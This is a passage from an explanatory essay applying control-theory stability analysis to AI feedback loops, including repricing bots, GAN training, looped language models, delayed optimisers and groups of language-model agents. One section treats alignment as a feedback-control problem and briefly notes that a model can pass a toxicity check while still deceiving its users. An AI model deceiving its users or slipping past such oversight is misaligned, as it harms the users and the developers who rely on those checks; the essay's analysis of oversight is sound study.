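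The pole test therefore still works when the loop moves in regular steps, but it uses a different transform and the poles must lie in a different region. The analyst has to calculate the poles for the loop as it actually acts.

### Irregular steps

So far, every interval has had the same length. Suppose the team reviews the bias a day or so after each release and then waits a month, so that kh alternates between 0.1 and 2.3. The steps then multiply the bias by 0.9 and −1.3 in turn, or by −1.17 over each pair. A bias of 10 becomes 9, −11.7, −10.5, 13.7, 12.3 and −16.0.

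The loop multiplies the factors, so its stability depends on the average logarithm of the factor's absolute value, not on the average interval. Here that logarithm averages 0.079, which means the bias grows by about 8 per cent a step. Using the average interval instead would give kh = 1.2 and a factor of −0.2, wrongly implying that the bias shrinks to 4 per cent of its size over each pair of steps. A loop can also be stable when an occasional interval is too long. If kh alternates between 0.5 and 2.3, each pair of steps multiplies the bias by −0.65, so the loop is stable.

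When the state has more than one number, even this average can fail. *Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling* (Hetel, Fiter and colleagues, 2017) surveys loops in which a digital controller measures a continuous process at varying intervals and holds its output constant between measurements. If the process is linear, each interval multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the interval's length, h. If h never changes, the loop is stable exactly when that matrix has a spectral radius below 1.

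One of their examples has two numbers in its state and is stable with steps of either 0.18 or 0.54, where the spectral radii are 0.78 and 0.71. Alternating the two step lengths makes the loop unstable. A short step followed by a long one has a spectral radius of about 1.005, although 0.78 × 0.71 = 0.55 would suggest rapid decay. This happens because a spectral radius describes the long run under one repeated matrix, and a single step can still enlarge a disturbance. A long step in this example turns the deviation (0, 1) into about (−4.8, −3.0). Further long steps would shrink it again, but the short step changes its direction first.

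Alternating between two steps can also stabilize a loop. In another example from the survey, steps of 2.126 and 3.950 each make the loop unstable when used alone, with spectral radii of about 1.09. Alternating them gives a spectral radius of 0.82 per pair of steps, so the loop settles.

Hetel and colleagues also report a theorem that Hsu and Sastry proved in 1987. If a linear loop is stable under continuous correction, it stays stable under correction in separate steps, however irregular, as long as no interval exceeds some maximum length. For the bias loop, any maximum below 2/k works, because every factor then lies between −1 and 1. For larger loops, the theorem shows that such a maximum exists but doesn't give its value, and much of the research in the survey is about estimating it.

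If the intervals repeat in a pattern, an analyst can treat one full cycle as a single step and apply the pole test to it, as with the factor of −1.17. Without a repeating pattern, the loop has no fixed set of poles, and its rule switches from step to step.

### Calls to a language model as samples

Engineers sometimes make the intervals irregular on purpose to save effort while little is happening. In event-triggered sampling, a controller acts when the state has drifted by a set amount. In self-triggered sampling, it uses each measurement to calculate when it will need the next one.

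*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this idea to language models that supervise physical systems such as robots and power grids. In its model, a conventional controller runs the machine at millisecond rates. Every few seconds or minutes, a language model resets some of the controller's parameters, such as its target or limits. These calls are sparse and irregular because each one is slow and expensive, and the gap between them is at least the time the language model takes to reply. Between calls the controller keeps the last parameters, which is again a zero-order hold.

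Du and Chan treat a failed call like a lost packet in a network. The old parameters stay in force, which in effect lengthens the step. The bias loop, with a language model in the team's place, gives a rough idea of the effect. At kh = 1.2 the factor is −0.2, well within the stable range, but one missed call doubles the interval and makes the factor −1.4.

Their example of a trigger is a rule that starts a new call once the change since the last measurement reaches a fraction σ of the current state. In the bias loop, the bias at time τ after a measurement is (1 − kτ) times the measured value. The rule therefore fires when kτ = σ/(1 + σ), and each step multiplies the bias by 1/(1 + σ). That factor is between 0 and 1 for every positive σ, so the loop never overshoots. With σ = 0.5, the bias shrinks by a third per call. If nothing disturbs the loop, the calls come at regular intervals.

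A slow model removes this protection. Du and Chan note that a reply reflects the state at the time of the call, so it is already out of date when it arrives. If the reply time is longer than the interval the trigger requires, the reply time determines how often the loop updates. If each new call starts when the previous reply arrives, the loop works from figures one step old and is stable only if k times the reply time is below 1. The trigger also needs a number for how far the state has drifted, which is available for a temperature but not obviously for a conversation.

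Clock time matters in loops that control a machine because the machine keeps moving between calls. The text of a conversation does not change between turns, so uneven pauses do not change a turn's effect on it. The poles of a conversation loop give growth or decay per round, however long a round takes.

### Two sellers and one book

The two Amazon sellers who priced a book about flies from each other's listings formed a loop of this kind. Michael Eisen's account, in the AI Incident Database, names them as profnath and bordeebook. With p for profnath's price and b for bordeebook's, one daily round is

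p(t+1) = 0.9983·b(t)

b(t+1) = 1.270589·p(t+1) = 1.2684·b(t).

The matrix for this pair has eigenvalues 0 and 1.2684. The first is 0 because profnath's old price has no effect on any later price. The second lies outside the unit circle, so the prices double about every 2.9 rounds.

Eisen's figures fit this rule closely. Two rounds after the first recorded prices, the rule gives $3,536,674 for bordeebook's copy, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. At the peak, after ten rounds, the rule is still within $40 of the recorded price. Few AI loops will fit a linear model this well. This one did because both programs only multiplied and neither had an upper limit.

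The order of the updates changes the poles but not the outcome. If both programs had repriced at the same moments, each using the other's previous price, the poles would have been ±1.126. Prices would have grown more slowly per step, but a change would have needed two steps to travel round the loop, so the growth per trip would still have been a factor of 1.126² ≈ 1.268.

The pole would have been inside the unit circle only if bordeebook had kept its markup below about 0.17 per cent, the amount by which profnath undercut it. Two sellers who each set their price at 0.9983 times the other's would form a stable loop, with prices multiplied by 0.9966 each round. Their prices would halve about every 204 rounds, approaching the equilibrium of zero.

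CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) quotes Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software, saying that price ceilings and floors easily prevent such a spiral. A ceiling doesn't move the pole, so prices climb just as fast until they reach the ceiling. Rosenman also said that pricing programs may change a price a few times an hour. At three rounds an hour, the same pole would double a price in just under an hour, and the book's tenfold rise would take less than three and a half hours.

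When profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April, bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.2706 times as much. The drop changed the loop's state, but bordeebook's program was evidently still applying the same rule. Six days later CNN found the book listed at $976.98, and Eisen thought the price was climbing again. Six daily rounds at the old rate would have raised bordeebook's price only to about $562, so someone had probably changed a price or a rule, or the programs had started repricing more often.

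## Can an AI system be given a transfer function?

The two Amazon programs each multiplied a price by a constant, so an analyst could find the loop's poles directly from their rules. Most deployed AI systems don't follow a rule that can be written so simply, so an analyst has to measure a system's response or replace the system with a simpler one. In both cases, the transfer function is meaningful only under certain conditions.

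A transfer function's input and output must be numbers. Text can be turned into numbers, for instance by scoring each message's hostility from 0 to 100. The transfer function would then describe how the hostility of prompts affects the hostility of replies. But two prompts with the same score can lead to very different replies, so a prompt's score may omit most of what determines the reply's score.

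The analyst also needs an operating point, a steady condition from which to measure deviations. The cooking feed had one at 50 per cent. A chatbot in general use has no obvious operating point, although an average over many conversations might work.

Disturbances must be small enough that the response to two together is the sum of the responses to each alone. One check is to double a disturbance and see whether the response doubles. For a smooth rule, this holds approximately near the operating point, where the analyst can replace the rule with its best linear approximation, a step called linearisation.

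*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) discusses an earlier attempt to fit a single linear map, covering all inputs, between successive layers of two language models. The fit explained only about 62 per cent of the deeper layers' outputs. A linearisation around one particular input can be far more accurate, but only for inputs close to it.

Finally, the rule has to stay fixed during the measurement. If an experiment takes six weeks and the provider replaces the model in the third week, the result describes neither version.

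### Measuring a transfer function

To measure a system's transfer function, engineers add a known signal to its input, record the input and output, and split both recordings into frequencies. Dividing output by input at each frequency gives the transfer function at that frequency. Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen (2020) describe the procedure for precision machines in *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control*. In one simulation, they inject a five-second mixture of sine waves twice and take 1,000 readings a second.

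When engineers estimate a transfer function by dividing the output's transform by the input's, it helps to average out noise first. A random input may contain almost nothing at some frequency, and dividing there leaves mostly noise. The early output also reflects what happened before the experiment, so they either wait for this transient to fade or estimate it and subtract it.

The operator of a recommender could raise and lower the share of cooking videos by one point on a fixed schedule and record the clicks. Time is the main obstacle in slow loops. Five repeats of a six-round oscillation take 30 rounds, which is five minutes if each round lasts ten seconds. With monthly retraining, they take two and a half years, and few AI products keep the same rule for that long.

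The operator already has logs of the running product, so it is tempting to use those instead. Suppose a chatbot has a length setting u, and each extra unit makes the average answer two words longer. Software lowers the setting by half a unit for every word by which answers exceed the target. Harder questions from users also lengthen answers, by v words. With y as the excess length,

y = 2u + v and u = −0.5y.

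Raising the setting lengthens answers, but an analyst would conclude the opposite from the logs, where long answers always accompany low settings and dividing y by u gives −2. That ratio is the inverse of the software's own rule for choosing u from y.

The operator can reduce the error by adding deliberate random changes d to the setting, so that u = d − 0.5y. For a system with true gain G and a controller with gain K, the formula that Evers and colleagues give then becomes

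estimated gain = (G·D − K·V)/(D + K²·V),

where D and V are the variances of d and v. Here G is 2 and K is 0.5.

| Variance of deliberate changes, relative to v | Estimated effect of the setting, in words per unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

An indirect method removes the bias without such large changes. The analyst measures the effect of d on y and the effect of d on u, then divides the first by the second. In the example, one unit of d ends up adding one word to the answers and half a unit to the setting, so the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, which is correct. This works because the deliberate changes are unrelated to how hard users' questions are.

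The guarantee holds only for linear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) explains that in a nonlinear loop the indirect method reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Analysing u and y directly can also work, but may require a correct model of the noise.

Opening the loop would avoid the problem, but this is often impractical. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) gives the usual reasons: the system may be unstable without feedback, or running it that way may be unsafe or too expensive. A shopping site, for example, can't easily ignore its customers' clicks for a year.

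In products with several loops, a measurement of one loop can also include the effects of others. Evers and colleagues tested two motors joined by an elastic connection, each with its own controller. When they measured one motor while the other's controller was running, the response included the path through the second motor and back. Similarly, a measurement of how users respond to a shopping assistant may include competitors' pricing programs responding to the same change. Such a measurement can be used to predict what happens while those programs stay the same, but it may no longer hold once one of them changes.

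The papers below that apply transfer functions to AI avoid these difficulties because they derive a transfer function from a simplified model, assume one, or build one into the system, rather than measuring one in this way.

### Training two networks against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that scores how real an image looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images above generated ones, and the generator to raise its images' scores. GANs were a leading method of image generation in the late 2010s, but their training often oscillated or diverged.

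Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory*, began with a toy version known as the Dirac GAN. Every real "image" is the same number c, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score φx. For a common variant, the Wasserstein GAN, training follows

θ′ = φ and φ′ = c − θ.

These equations are linear, and the transfer function from c to θ is 1/(s² + 1). Its poles are ±j, so the generator's output oscillates around the correct value forever. Other variants have nonlinear equations, which Xu and colleagues linearised around the equilibrium.

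They then added negative feedback to the discriminator by subtracting λφ from its rate of change. This changes the denominator to s² + λs + 1, and any positive λ moves both poles into the left half-plane. At λ = 1 the poles are −0.5 ± 0.87j, the same pair as in the three-stage loop at K = 1. The feedback doesn't move the equilibrium, because φ is zero there.

For full-size networks, the counterpart of this feedback is a penalty on the square of the discriminator's scores. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. The penalty reduced the distance from 105.2 to 21.1 for the Wasserstein GAN and from 28.5 to 21.5 for the standard GAN. The best older penalty they tested on the Wasserstein GAN reached 28.2.

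The pole test was less successful at predicting which networks needed the penalty. For the standard GAN and another variant, the linearised toy model had stable poles even without the penalty, yet the full networks diverged. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks' nonlinearity is mainly responsible.

They also note that training moves in steps, so the z-transform would be a better tool. In the toy example, if both numbers update simultaneously with step size h, the uncontrolled poles become 1 ± jh, which lie outside the unit circle for every h. At h = 0.1, the oscillation's amplitude doubles about every 139 steps, although it never grows in the continuous version. With feedback and λ below 2, the stepping loop is stable only if h is smaller than λ.

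### Overshoot as an explanation of hallucination

In *Using Laplace Transform To Optimize the Hallucination of Generation Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the much larger claim that Laplace analysis reveals the fundamental reason why generative models hallucinate (produce confident errors). They propose that a model's weights overshoot and oscillate during training, and that choosing a suitable optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, can prevent the resulting errors.

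The practical part of this proposal is reasonable. If a simulation that takes little compute could predict which optimiser suits which model, it would save compute-heavy training runs. Kang and colleagues simulated seven optimisers and used them to train models on handwritten digits. Adam, a widely used optimiser, did best for an ordinary GAN in both the simulation and the generated digits. For CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another, a fuzzy-logic controller did best in both.

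However, they only assume the link to hallucination: "We assume that the overshoot and vibration is the source of hallucination." They also assign every model a second-order transfer function, 1/(s² + P_a·s + P_b), because they do not know the real one. With positive coefficients, such a system overshoots exactly when P_a² is less than 4P_b. They did not measure either coefficient in a real model, so whether a simulation overshoots depends on the values someone chose.

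The GAN derivation multiplies the transforms of two signals, and the resulting transform for the generator contains a square root. A linear system with a finite-dimensional state cannot produce that from a constant input, because the transform of its response is always a ratio of polynomials. The usual pole test therefore does not apply to this expression.

The evidence on optimisers is also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues judged the digits by eye and did not measure how the error rate varied with overshoot. They trained a third type of model, a diffusion model, without simulating it, and found that only Adam and its relatives produced readable digits. They suggest that Adam's stronger vibration helps it adjust quickly. They accept that some vibration is useful, but unless they specify how much, their account can explain either outcome.

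To test whether overshoot during training causes hallucination, researchers would have to vary the overshoot while keeping the model and data the same, then count errors in the finished models. They would also have to explain how a temporary swing in the weights has a lasting effect, since models hallucinate long after their weights have stopped changing.

### Keeping a looped language model from diverging

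A looped language model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. This gives it more computation without more weights, but the state can grow until training fails. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e),

where h is the hidden state, e the encoded input and R the nonlinear work of the layers. They drop R and apply the pole test to what remains, which is stable when the spectral radius of A is below 1. In one earlier design A was the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. In another, training could give A any value.

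Their model, Parcae, makes A diagonal, with each diagonal entry of the form exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where Δ is a positive step size and a is a parameter that training can change freely. This is again the relation z = e^(sh), with s = −exp(a) and h = Δ. Each entry always lies between 0 and 1, so no training step can make the linear part unstable.

With the constraint, Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, from 0.0002 to 0.001, while the earlier design succeeded only at the lowest. Runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more. Adding the constraint to a 140-million-parameter model that had diverged made its training converge, which suggests that the large spectral radius was a cause of the divergence and not just a symptom.

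Parcae also predicted text better than earlier looped models, with up to 6.3 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With 770 million parameters, it scored 25.07 on Core, a collection of language tasks, against 25.45 for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Parcae ran its middle layers eight times to reach that score, so the saving is mainly in memory. The constraint alone did not prevent sudden jumps in the loss late in training, so Prairie and colleagues also had to normalise the input.

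*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) studies a small variant of Parcae and gives a likely reason why the test works even though it ignores R. The layers normalise their inputs, which keeps the size of R below some constant C. If the spectral radius ρ of A is below 1, the state can never settle above C/(1 − ρ), much as the cooking feed's equilibrium was c/(1 − g). The linear constraint therefore keeps the state from growing without bound.

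Passing the test on A does not ensure that the state settles. If the state is a single number, each pass multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by A + R′, where R′ is the slope of R there. If A is 0.5 and R′ is 0.7, the factor is 1.2 and the deviation grows, even though A passes the test. To determine whether a fixed point is stable, analysts have to linearise the whole loop there, as *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) does. In Buehlmaier's experiments, a minority of randomly initialised models had not settled after 20,000 passes.

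Buehlmaier trained a small model whose fixed point became more stable during training, but which gave correct answers only within a few passes of the number used in training. With more passes, it approached its fixed point and stopped giving correct answers, so settling was not what made the model useful, either.

### Optimisers that use old gradients

When many machines train one model together, a machine may finish its calculation after others have already changed the weights. The optimiser then works from an old gradient, the slope of the loss at an earlier set of weights. With step size α and a delay of τ steps, gradient descent follows

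x(k+1) = x(k) − α∇f(x(k−τ)),

where x is the weights and ∇f the gradient of the loss f. The update only adds up past gradients, so it is linear, and any nonlinearity is in how the gradient depends on the weights. Anagnostides and Panageas (2021), in *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods*, therefore give the optimiser its own transfer function. For gradient descent without delay, it is −α/(z − 1).

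If the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, the gradient is linear too and the pole test covers the whole loop. The poles are the same as in the example of the team that corrected a bias at intervals, with αλ in place of kh. For stability, αλ must therefore be below 2 without delay and below 1 with a delay of one step.

Delay also slows training that remains stable. Optimisers often use momentum, which carries part of the last move into the next one. How much this helps depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Without delay, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ for plain gradient descent and to √κ for the best momentum methods. In *DREAM*, Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues (2026) prove that the two classical momentum methods lose this advantage under any fixed delay, whatever constant settings they use. For Nesterov's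 method at its best settings, a hundredfold increase in κ multiplies the number of steps by about 22 with a one-step delay, compared with 10 without delay.

Their own method, DREAM, calculates the gradient at a point further ahead in the direction of the last move. The distance ahead is (2τ + ½) times that move, so it grows with the delay. This restores the √κ dependence when κ is large enough, although the number of steps still grows in proportion to 2τ + 1.

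Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues found the limits of the classical methods by studying poles on quadratic losses. They point out that stability on quadratic losses does not guarantee the same speed on other losses. For other losses, they split the gradient into a linear part and a remainder with limited slope, then use a guarantee for linear systems connected to a bounded nonlinearity. Their theorem requires the loss to have a single minimum and curvature between known limits, conditions that the loss of a large neural network generally does not meet.

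Within those limits, this is the soundest of the four applications. The transfer function is exact because a programmer wrote the linear part, and the proof also accounts for the nonlinear part.

All four applications concern training or computation inside a model. The researchers could read every number in the state, repeat a run from the same starting point and change the rule if they disliked the result. When a model's outputs return to it through users, markets or other companies' agents, people and programs that the analyst can't inspect or reset determine part of the loop's rule.

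### Alignment as a control problem

In February 2025 Beren Millidge argued that control theory should be central to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the values their developers intend. Much of this work goes into getting a model's training right before release, but the model's values may drift if it keeps learning afterwards or helps to build its successors. Millidge compares relying on near-perfect initial training to aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering it. A tiny error at launch would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres, so real spacecraft reach their destinations by correcting their course on the way.

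A loop described by a single number shows why this argument is strong. Suppose each round of self-modification multiplies a deviation by 1.2, as in the unstable version of the cooking feed. If developers remove 30 per cent of the deviation before each round, the factor falls to 0.84, and a deviation of 10 points shrinks to 1.7 after ten rounds instead of growing to 62. The developers do not need to know the original factor precisely, because the same correction shrinks the deviation for any factor below about 1.43.

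Millidge adds that a simple controller can manage a complicated system, as a thermostat does. Keeping the system close to its target also keeps it where a linear approximation is accurate. Delay need not be a problem if developers can pause the model after each round, test it and correct it before it continues. They would need sensors, such as behavioural tests and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and corrections, such as further training, that reliably move the model toward the target.

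A critic replied that a controller needs a precise set-point (the target value) and a reliable way to detect how far a model is from it, and that alignment has neither. With both, the critic argued, developers could adjust the weights until the model reached the target, and would not need control theory. If the measurement is imperfect, optimising against it will exploit its flaws.

The point about measurement is the stronger one. If the sensor in the one-number loop always reads 2 points too high, the factor is still 0.84 and the loop still passes the pole test, but it now settles with a true deviation of −4.5. The suggestion that good sensors would make control theory unnecessary is less convincing, because adjusting weights in response to a measured error is itself feedback control. It has the same problems with step size and delay that optimisers have, and developers would have to keep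 doing it for as long as the model kept changing.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes a formal case for using control theory in alignment. Perrier argues that control theory remains useful where a system is hard to model, because it has tools for estimating uncertainty. In the worked example, training changes the weights w by a chosen amount plus noise, and a safety score is y = c·w plus more noise, where c is a known list of coefficients. The controller keeps y near a given target, such as a low toxicity score.

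The critic's objection applies to the known c and the given target. For a toxicity score, a developer can at least choose a target and estimate c near the current weights by changing them slightly and measuring the score. This would give a usable local model of that score, though an AI system can have low toxicity and still deceive its users. Nobody has a comparable score for alignment as a whole, so there is no output yet for which to define a transfer function.

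## How can the pole test mislead when the loop is nonlinear or changing?

The pole test assumes a fixed linear rule, but few deployed AI systems follow one over their whole operating range. Users stop reacting to repeated warnings, filters switch on at a set score, and providers replace their models. The poles of a linear approximation near an equilibrium can still be useful, but they support weaker conclusions than the poles of a linear loop.

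### Lyapunov's linearisation theorem

In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov worked out when a linear approximation is reliable. Suppose a loop follows x′ = f(x), where f is smooth, and has an equilibrium x*. The slopes of f at x* form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are the poles of the linearised loop.

If every pole has a negative real part, the loop returns to x* from any starting state close enough to it. If any pole has a positive real part, x* is unstable, and arbitrarily small disturbances can carry the loop a fixed distance away. For a loop that moves in discrete steps, x* is stable in the same sense if every pole lies inside the unit circle and unstable if any pole lies outside it.

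In the simplest case, a loop's state is a single number x that changes at rate f(x), with an equilibrium at zero. Near zero, f(x) equals px plus a remainder that shrinks faster than x does. If p is not zero, the remainder is smaller in magnitude than px close enough to the equilibrium, so the sign of p determines whether x moves toward zero or away from it.

The theorem does not specify how close is "close enough", or where an unstable loop goes. It is also inconclusive when the rightmost pole lies exactly on the imaginary axis, because stability then depends on the remainder. For example, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ both have a pole at 0 when linearized at x = 0. Starting from x = 0.1, the first loop takes 150 time units to halve its deviation, while the second becomes infinite at t = 50.

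Near-boundary cases occur in models of AI systems too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) models large populations of language models that choose between two words. Full consensus on either word is an equilibrium, and for most combinations of model and word pair, at least one is stable. For Llama models choosing between "old" and "young", one consensus was unstable and the largest eigenvalue at the other was almost zero. Linearisation gives little information about the stability of the second, and the simulated population did not reach consensus.

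### Stable only near the equilibrium

The linear approximation of the loop x′ = −x + x³ around x = 0 has a pole at −1, so it predicts that any deviation from zero halves every 0.69 time units. The exact solution agrees only for small deviations.

| Starting value | What the loop does |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | halves in 0.70 |
| 0.5 | halves in 0.80 |
| 0.9 | halves in 1.41 |
| 0.99 | halves in 2.51 |
| 1.01 | becomes infinite at 1.96 |
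| 1.1 | becomes infinite at 0.88 |

The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to it. Here it runs from −1 to 1. The pole does not determine these limits. For example, x′ = −x + x³/100 also has a pole of −1 at zero, but its region runs from −10 to 10. Bechhoefer calls this condition metastability and compares it to a ball in a shallow hollow, which rolls back after a small push but escapes after a hard one. A team that tests only with small pushes will always see the loop recover. The table suggests a practical clue, since recovery from larger pushes takes longer than the pole predicts.

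Groups of language models can have a boundary of this kind. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) models a large group whose members answer a question and then repeatedly adopt the majority answer among the peers they see, weighted by confidence. If p is the fraction of agents with the correct answer, the model has an unstable equilibrium at

p* = μr/(1 + μr),

where μ is the fraction of wrong agents who share the same wrong answer and r is the ratio of wrong agents' confidence to correct agents'. Above p*, the correct answer spreads. Below it, the wrong one does. The measured r averaged 0.95, so wrong agents were nearly as confident as correct ones. If they all gave the same wrong answer, the correct answer would need an initial share of about 49 per cent to win. If only half of them shared an answer, 32 per cent would be enough. Correcting one agent in a group that mostly agrees on the right answer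 would therefore reveal nothing about a group that starts just below p*.

A limit on how fast a team can correct a bias also creates a boundary between biases that shrink and biases that grow. Suppose a bias x in a model's outputs grows by itself at a rate of 1 per week, and a team removes it at a rate of 2x but can't remove more than 1 unit per week. Near zero the rule is x′ = x − 2x = −x, which has a pole at −1 and passes the pole test comfortably. Above x = 0.5 the team reaches its limit, and the rule becomes x′ = x − 1. A bias of 0.9 still shrinks, but a bias of 1.1 grows to 3 within three weeks while the team works at full capacity. Every controller has such a limit, which engineers call saturation.

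Saturation can also make recovery much slower than the poles predict. Suppose software corrects an error by an amount equal to the running total of past errors, up to a maximum correction of 1. Without the maximum, this loop has a pole of −1 per week. Then an outside disturbance adds 3 to the error for ten weeks. The correction quickly reaches its maximum, leaving an error of 2 that accumulates until the total is about 20. When the disturbance ends, the total has to fall back to 1 before the correction can shrink, so the software applies the full correction for about 19 more weeks and holds the error at −1. Bechhoefer describes this problem, called integral windup, and its standard remedy, which is to freeze the total whenever the correction is at its limit. An automatic filter that grows stricter with every complaint could have the same problem if complaints keep arriving after it has reached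 its strictest setting.

### Unstable but bounded

An unstable pole suggests explosive growth, but many quantities in AI systems, such as a share of a feed, cannot grow indefinitely. A simple rule with such a limit is

x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x(t)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that nearly equals its input around zero and never exceeds 1 in size. The slope at zero is 1.5, so the equilibrium there is unstable.

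| Round | Linear prediction | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 4.38 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 0.86 |

The loop settles at about 0.859. The slope there is 0.39, so small disturbances now shrink by more than half each round. A start of −0.01 would have led to −0.859 instead. In a bounded loop, instability therefore appears as lock-in, where a tiny early difference selects one of two lasting outcomes. Reversing the outcome takes a much larger push. A single push must exceed 0.859 to carry the state past zero. A steady push c, which changes the rule to tanh(1.5x − c), can be weaker, but it must exceed 0.21 to eliminate the upper equilibrium. Once the state has crossed over, removing the push does not bring it back, a dependence on history that physicists call hysteresis.

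De Marzo, Castellano and García (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found nearly the same rule in groups of language models. They measured how likely an agent was to favour the first of two options when the group's average opinion was m, on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability was approximately ½(1 + tanh(βm)), where β is how strongly the majority pulls the agent. If all the agents in a large group updated together, the average opinion would follow m(t+1) = tanh(βm(t)), so β is the loop gain when the group is evenly split. When β is below 1, the agents do not coordinate. For most models, β fell as the group grew.

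A test of the slope at an even split (m = 0) may still miss a lock-in. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that agents always followed a three-to-one majority (m = 0.5) at every group size, and that only their response to weak majorities declined in larger groups. A group could then have a slope below 1 at m = 0, so that small majorities fade, yet reach full consensus from a three-to-one majority. The tanh formula would not predict this, since with β = 0.9 it turns an average of 0.5 into 0.42, and an analyst who fitted β near m = 0 would conclude that no consensus could last.

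Hysteresis also appears in experiments. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. The curve was S-shaped, with a threshold that depended on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and the agent's disposition. In groups of such agents, consensus sustained itself and was much harder to remove than to establish.

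### Runaway in finite time

A linear loop with a positive pole grows exponentially, which means that its doubling time is constant. In the loop x′ = x², the doubling time shrinks as x grows. From a start of 0.1, the first doubling takes 5 time units, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10, and the solution

x(t) = 1/(10 − t)

is infinite at t = 10, so it has no Laplace transform.

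The early data understate how fast x will grow. At the start, x grows at 10 per cent per time unit, and extrapolating that rate gives x = 0.25 at t = 9, but the actual value is 1. Linearising at the equilibrium x = 0 does not help, because the pole there is zero.

A loop that moves in discrete steps cannot reach infinity in finitely many steps, but under the same rule it still grows faster than any exponential. With x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)², a starting value of 0.1 grows to 0.99 after 11 steps, 40 after 14 and 2.6 million after 16.

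AI research done by AI systems could have this form if each gain in ability raised the percentage rate of further gains. From a positive start, the solution of x′ = xᵖ becomes infinite in finite time if and only if p is above 1. A forecast of finite-time runaway therefore depends on p, but small differences in p are hard to detect in the data available early on, when the forecast would be most useful. The supply of chips and energy and the slowness of experiments would also limit such a loop long before x became infinite. The date t = 10 is best read as the time by which the equation must have stopped applying.

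### Thresholds

Some rules can't be linearised because they have no useful slope at their equilibrium. Suppose a platform switches a strict filter on when harmful posts exceed a target and off when they fall below it. Engineers call such a switch a relay. If y is the deviation from the target, the relay outputs −M when y is positive and +M when y is negative. The output jumps at y = 0, so it has no slope there.

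Let the relay drive the three-stage process 1/(s + 1)³ from earlier, with the stages standing for delays in reporting, review and users' reactions. That loop became unstable at a gain of 8, where it oscillated at a frequency of √3. The describing-function method treats the relay as a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. If y is a sine wave of amplitude X, the relay puts out a square wave of height M. The part of that square wave at the original frequency has amplitude 4M/π, so the relay's effective gain is

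N(X) = 4M/(πX).

Setting N equal to 8 gives X = M/(2π), or about 0.16M. Smaller oscillations grow because the effective gain is above 8, and larger ones shrink because it is below 8. The loop therefore approaches a limit cycle, a self-sustained oscillation of fixed size. If the filter's two settings push the level of harmful posts up or down by ten points, the level will keep swinging by about 1.6 points either way.

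The method omits the square wave's higher frequencies, which the three stages mostly filter out. At the output, the next frequency component is less than 2 per cent of the size of the main one. Solving the loop exactly between switches gives an amplitude of 0.163M and a period of 3.68, compared with the method's 0.159M and 3.63.

The pole test is more misleading when the relay has a dead zone. Suppose the platform does nothing while y is within 0.05M of the target. Then there is no feedback near the equilibrium, and all three poles are at −1. But by the same method, an oscillation larger than about 0.053M grows to a limit cycle of amplitude 0.15M. The platform would see small disturbances die away and could wrongly conclude that its policy doesn't cause oscillation.

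A single loop can have several such cycles. In a third-order example, *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function* (2026) finds none, one or three limit cycles, depending on the gain. When there are three, two are stable, so the size of the initial disturbance determines the size of the lasting oscillation.

The describing-function method is approximate, and it can fail near the point where cycles appear. *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) examines Mstislav Keldysh's model of a damper that suppresses flutter, a dangerous vibration in aircraft. The method predicts two limit cycles whenever a certain damping ratio is below −2.08, but simulations show both at −2.9 and neither at −2.095. The method also assumes a symmetric oscillation with two switches per cycle. *Relay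 self-oscillations for second order, stable, nonminimum phase plants* (2018) lists third-order relay loops that break this assumption, with asymmetric cycles or with four or infinitely many switches per cycle.

### Rules that change over time

As the loops with irregular steps showed, alternating between two stable rules can make a linear loop unstable. A simpler example has two rules for a state (x, y):

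- Rule A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0).
- Rule B turns (x, y) into (0, 2x).

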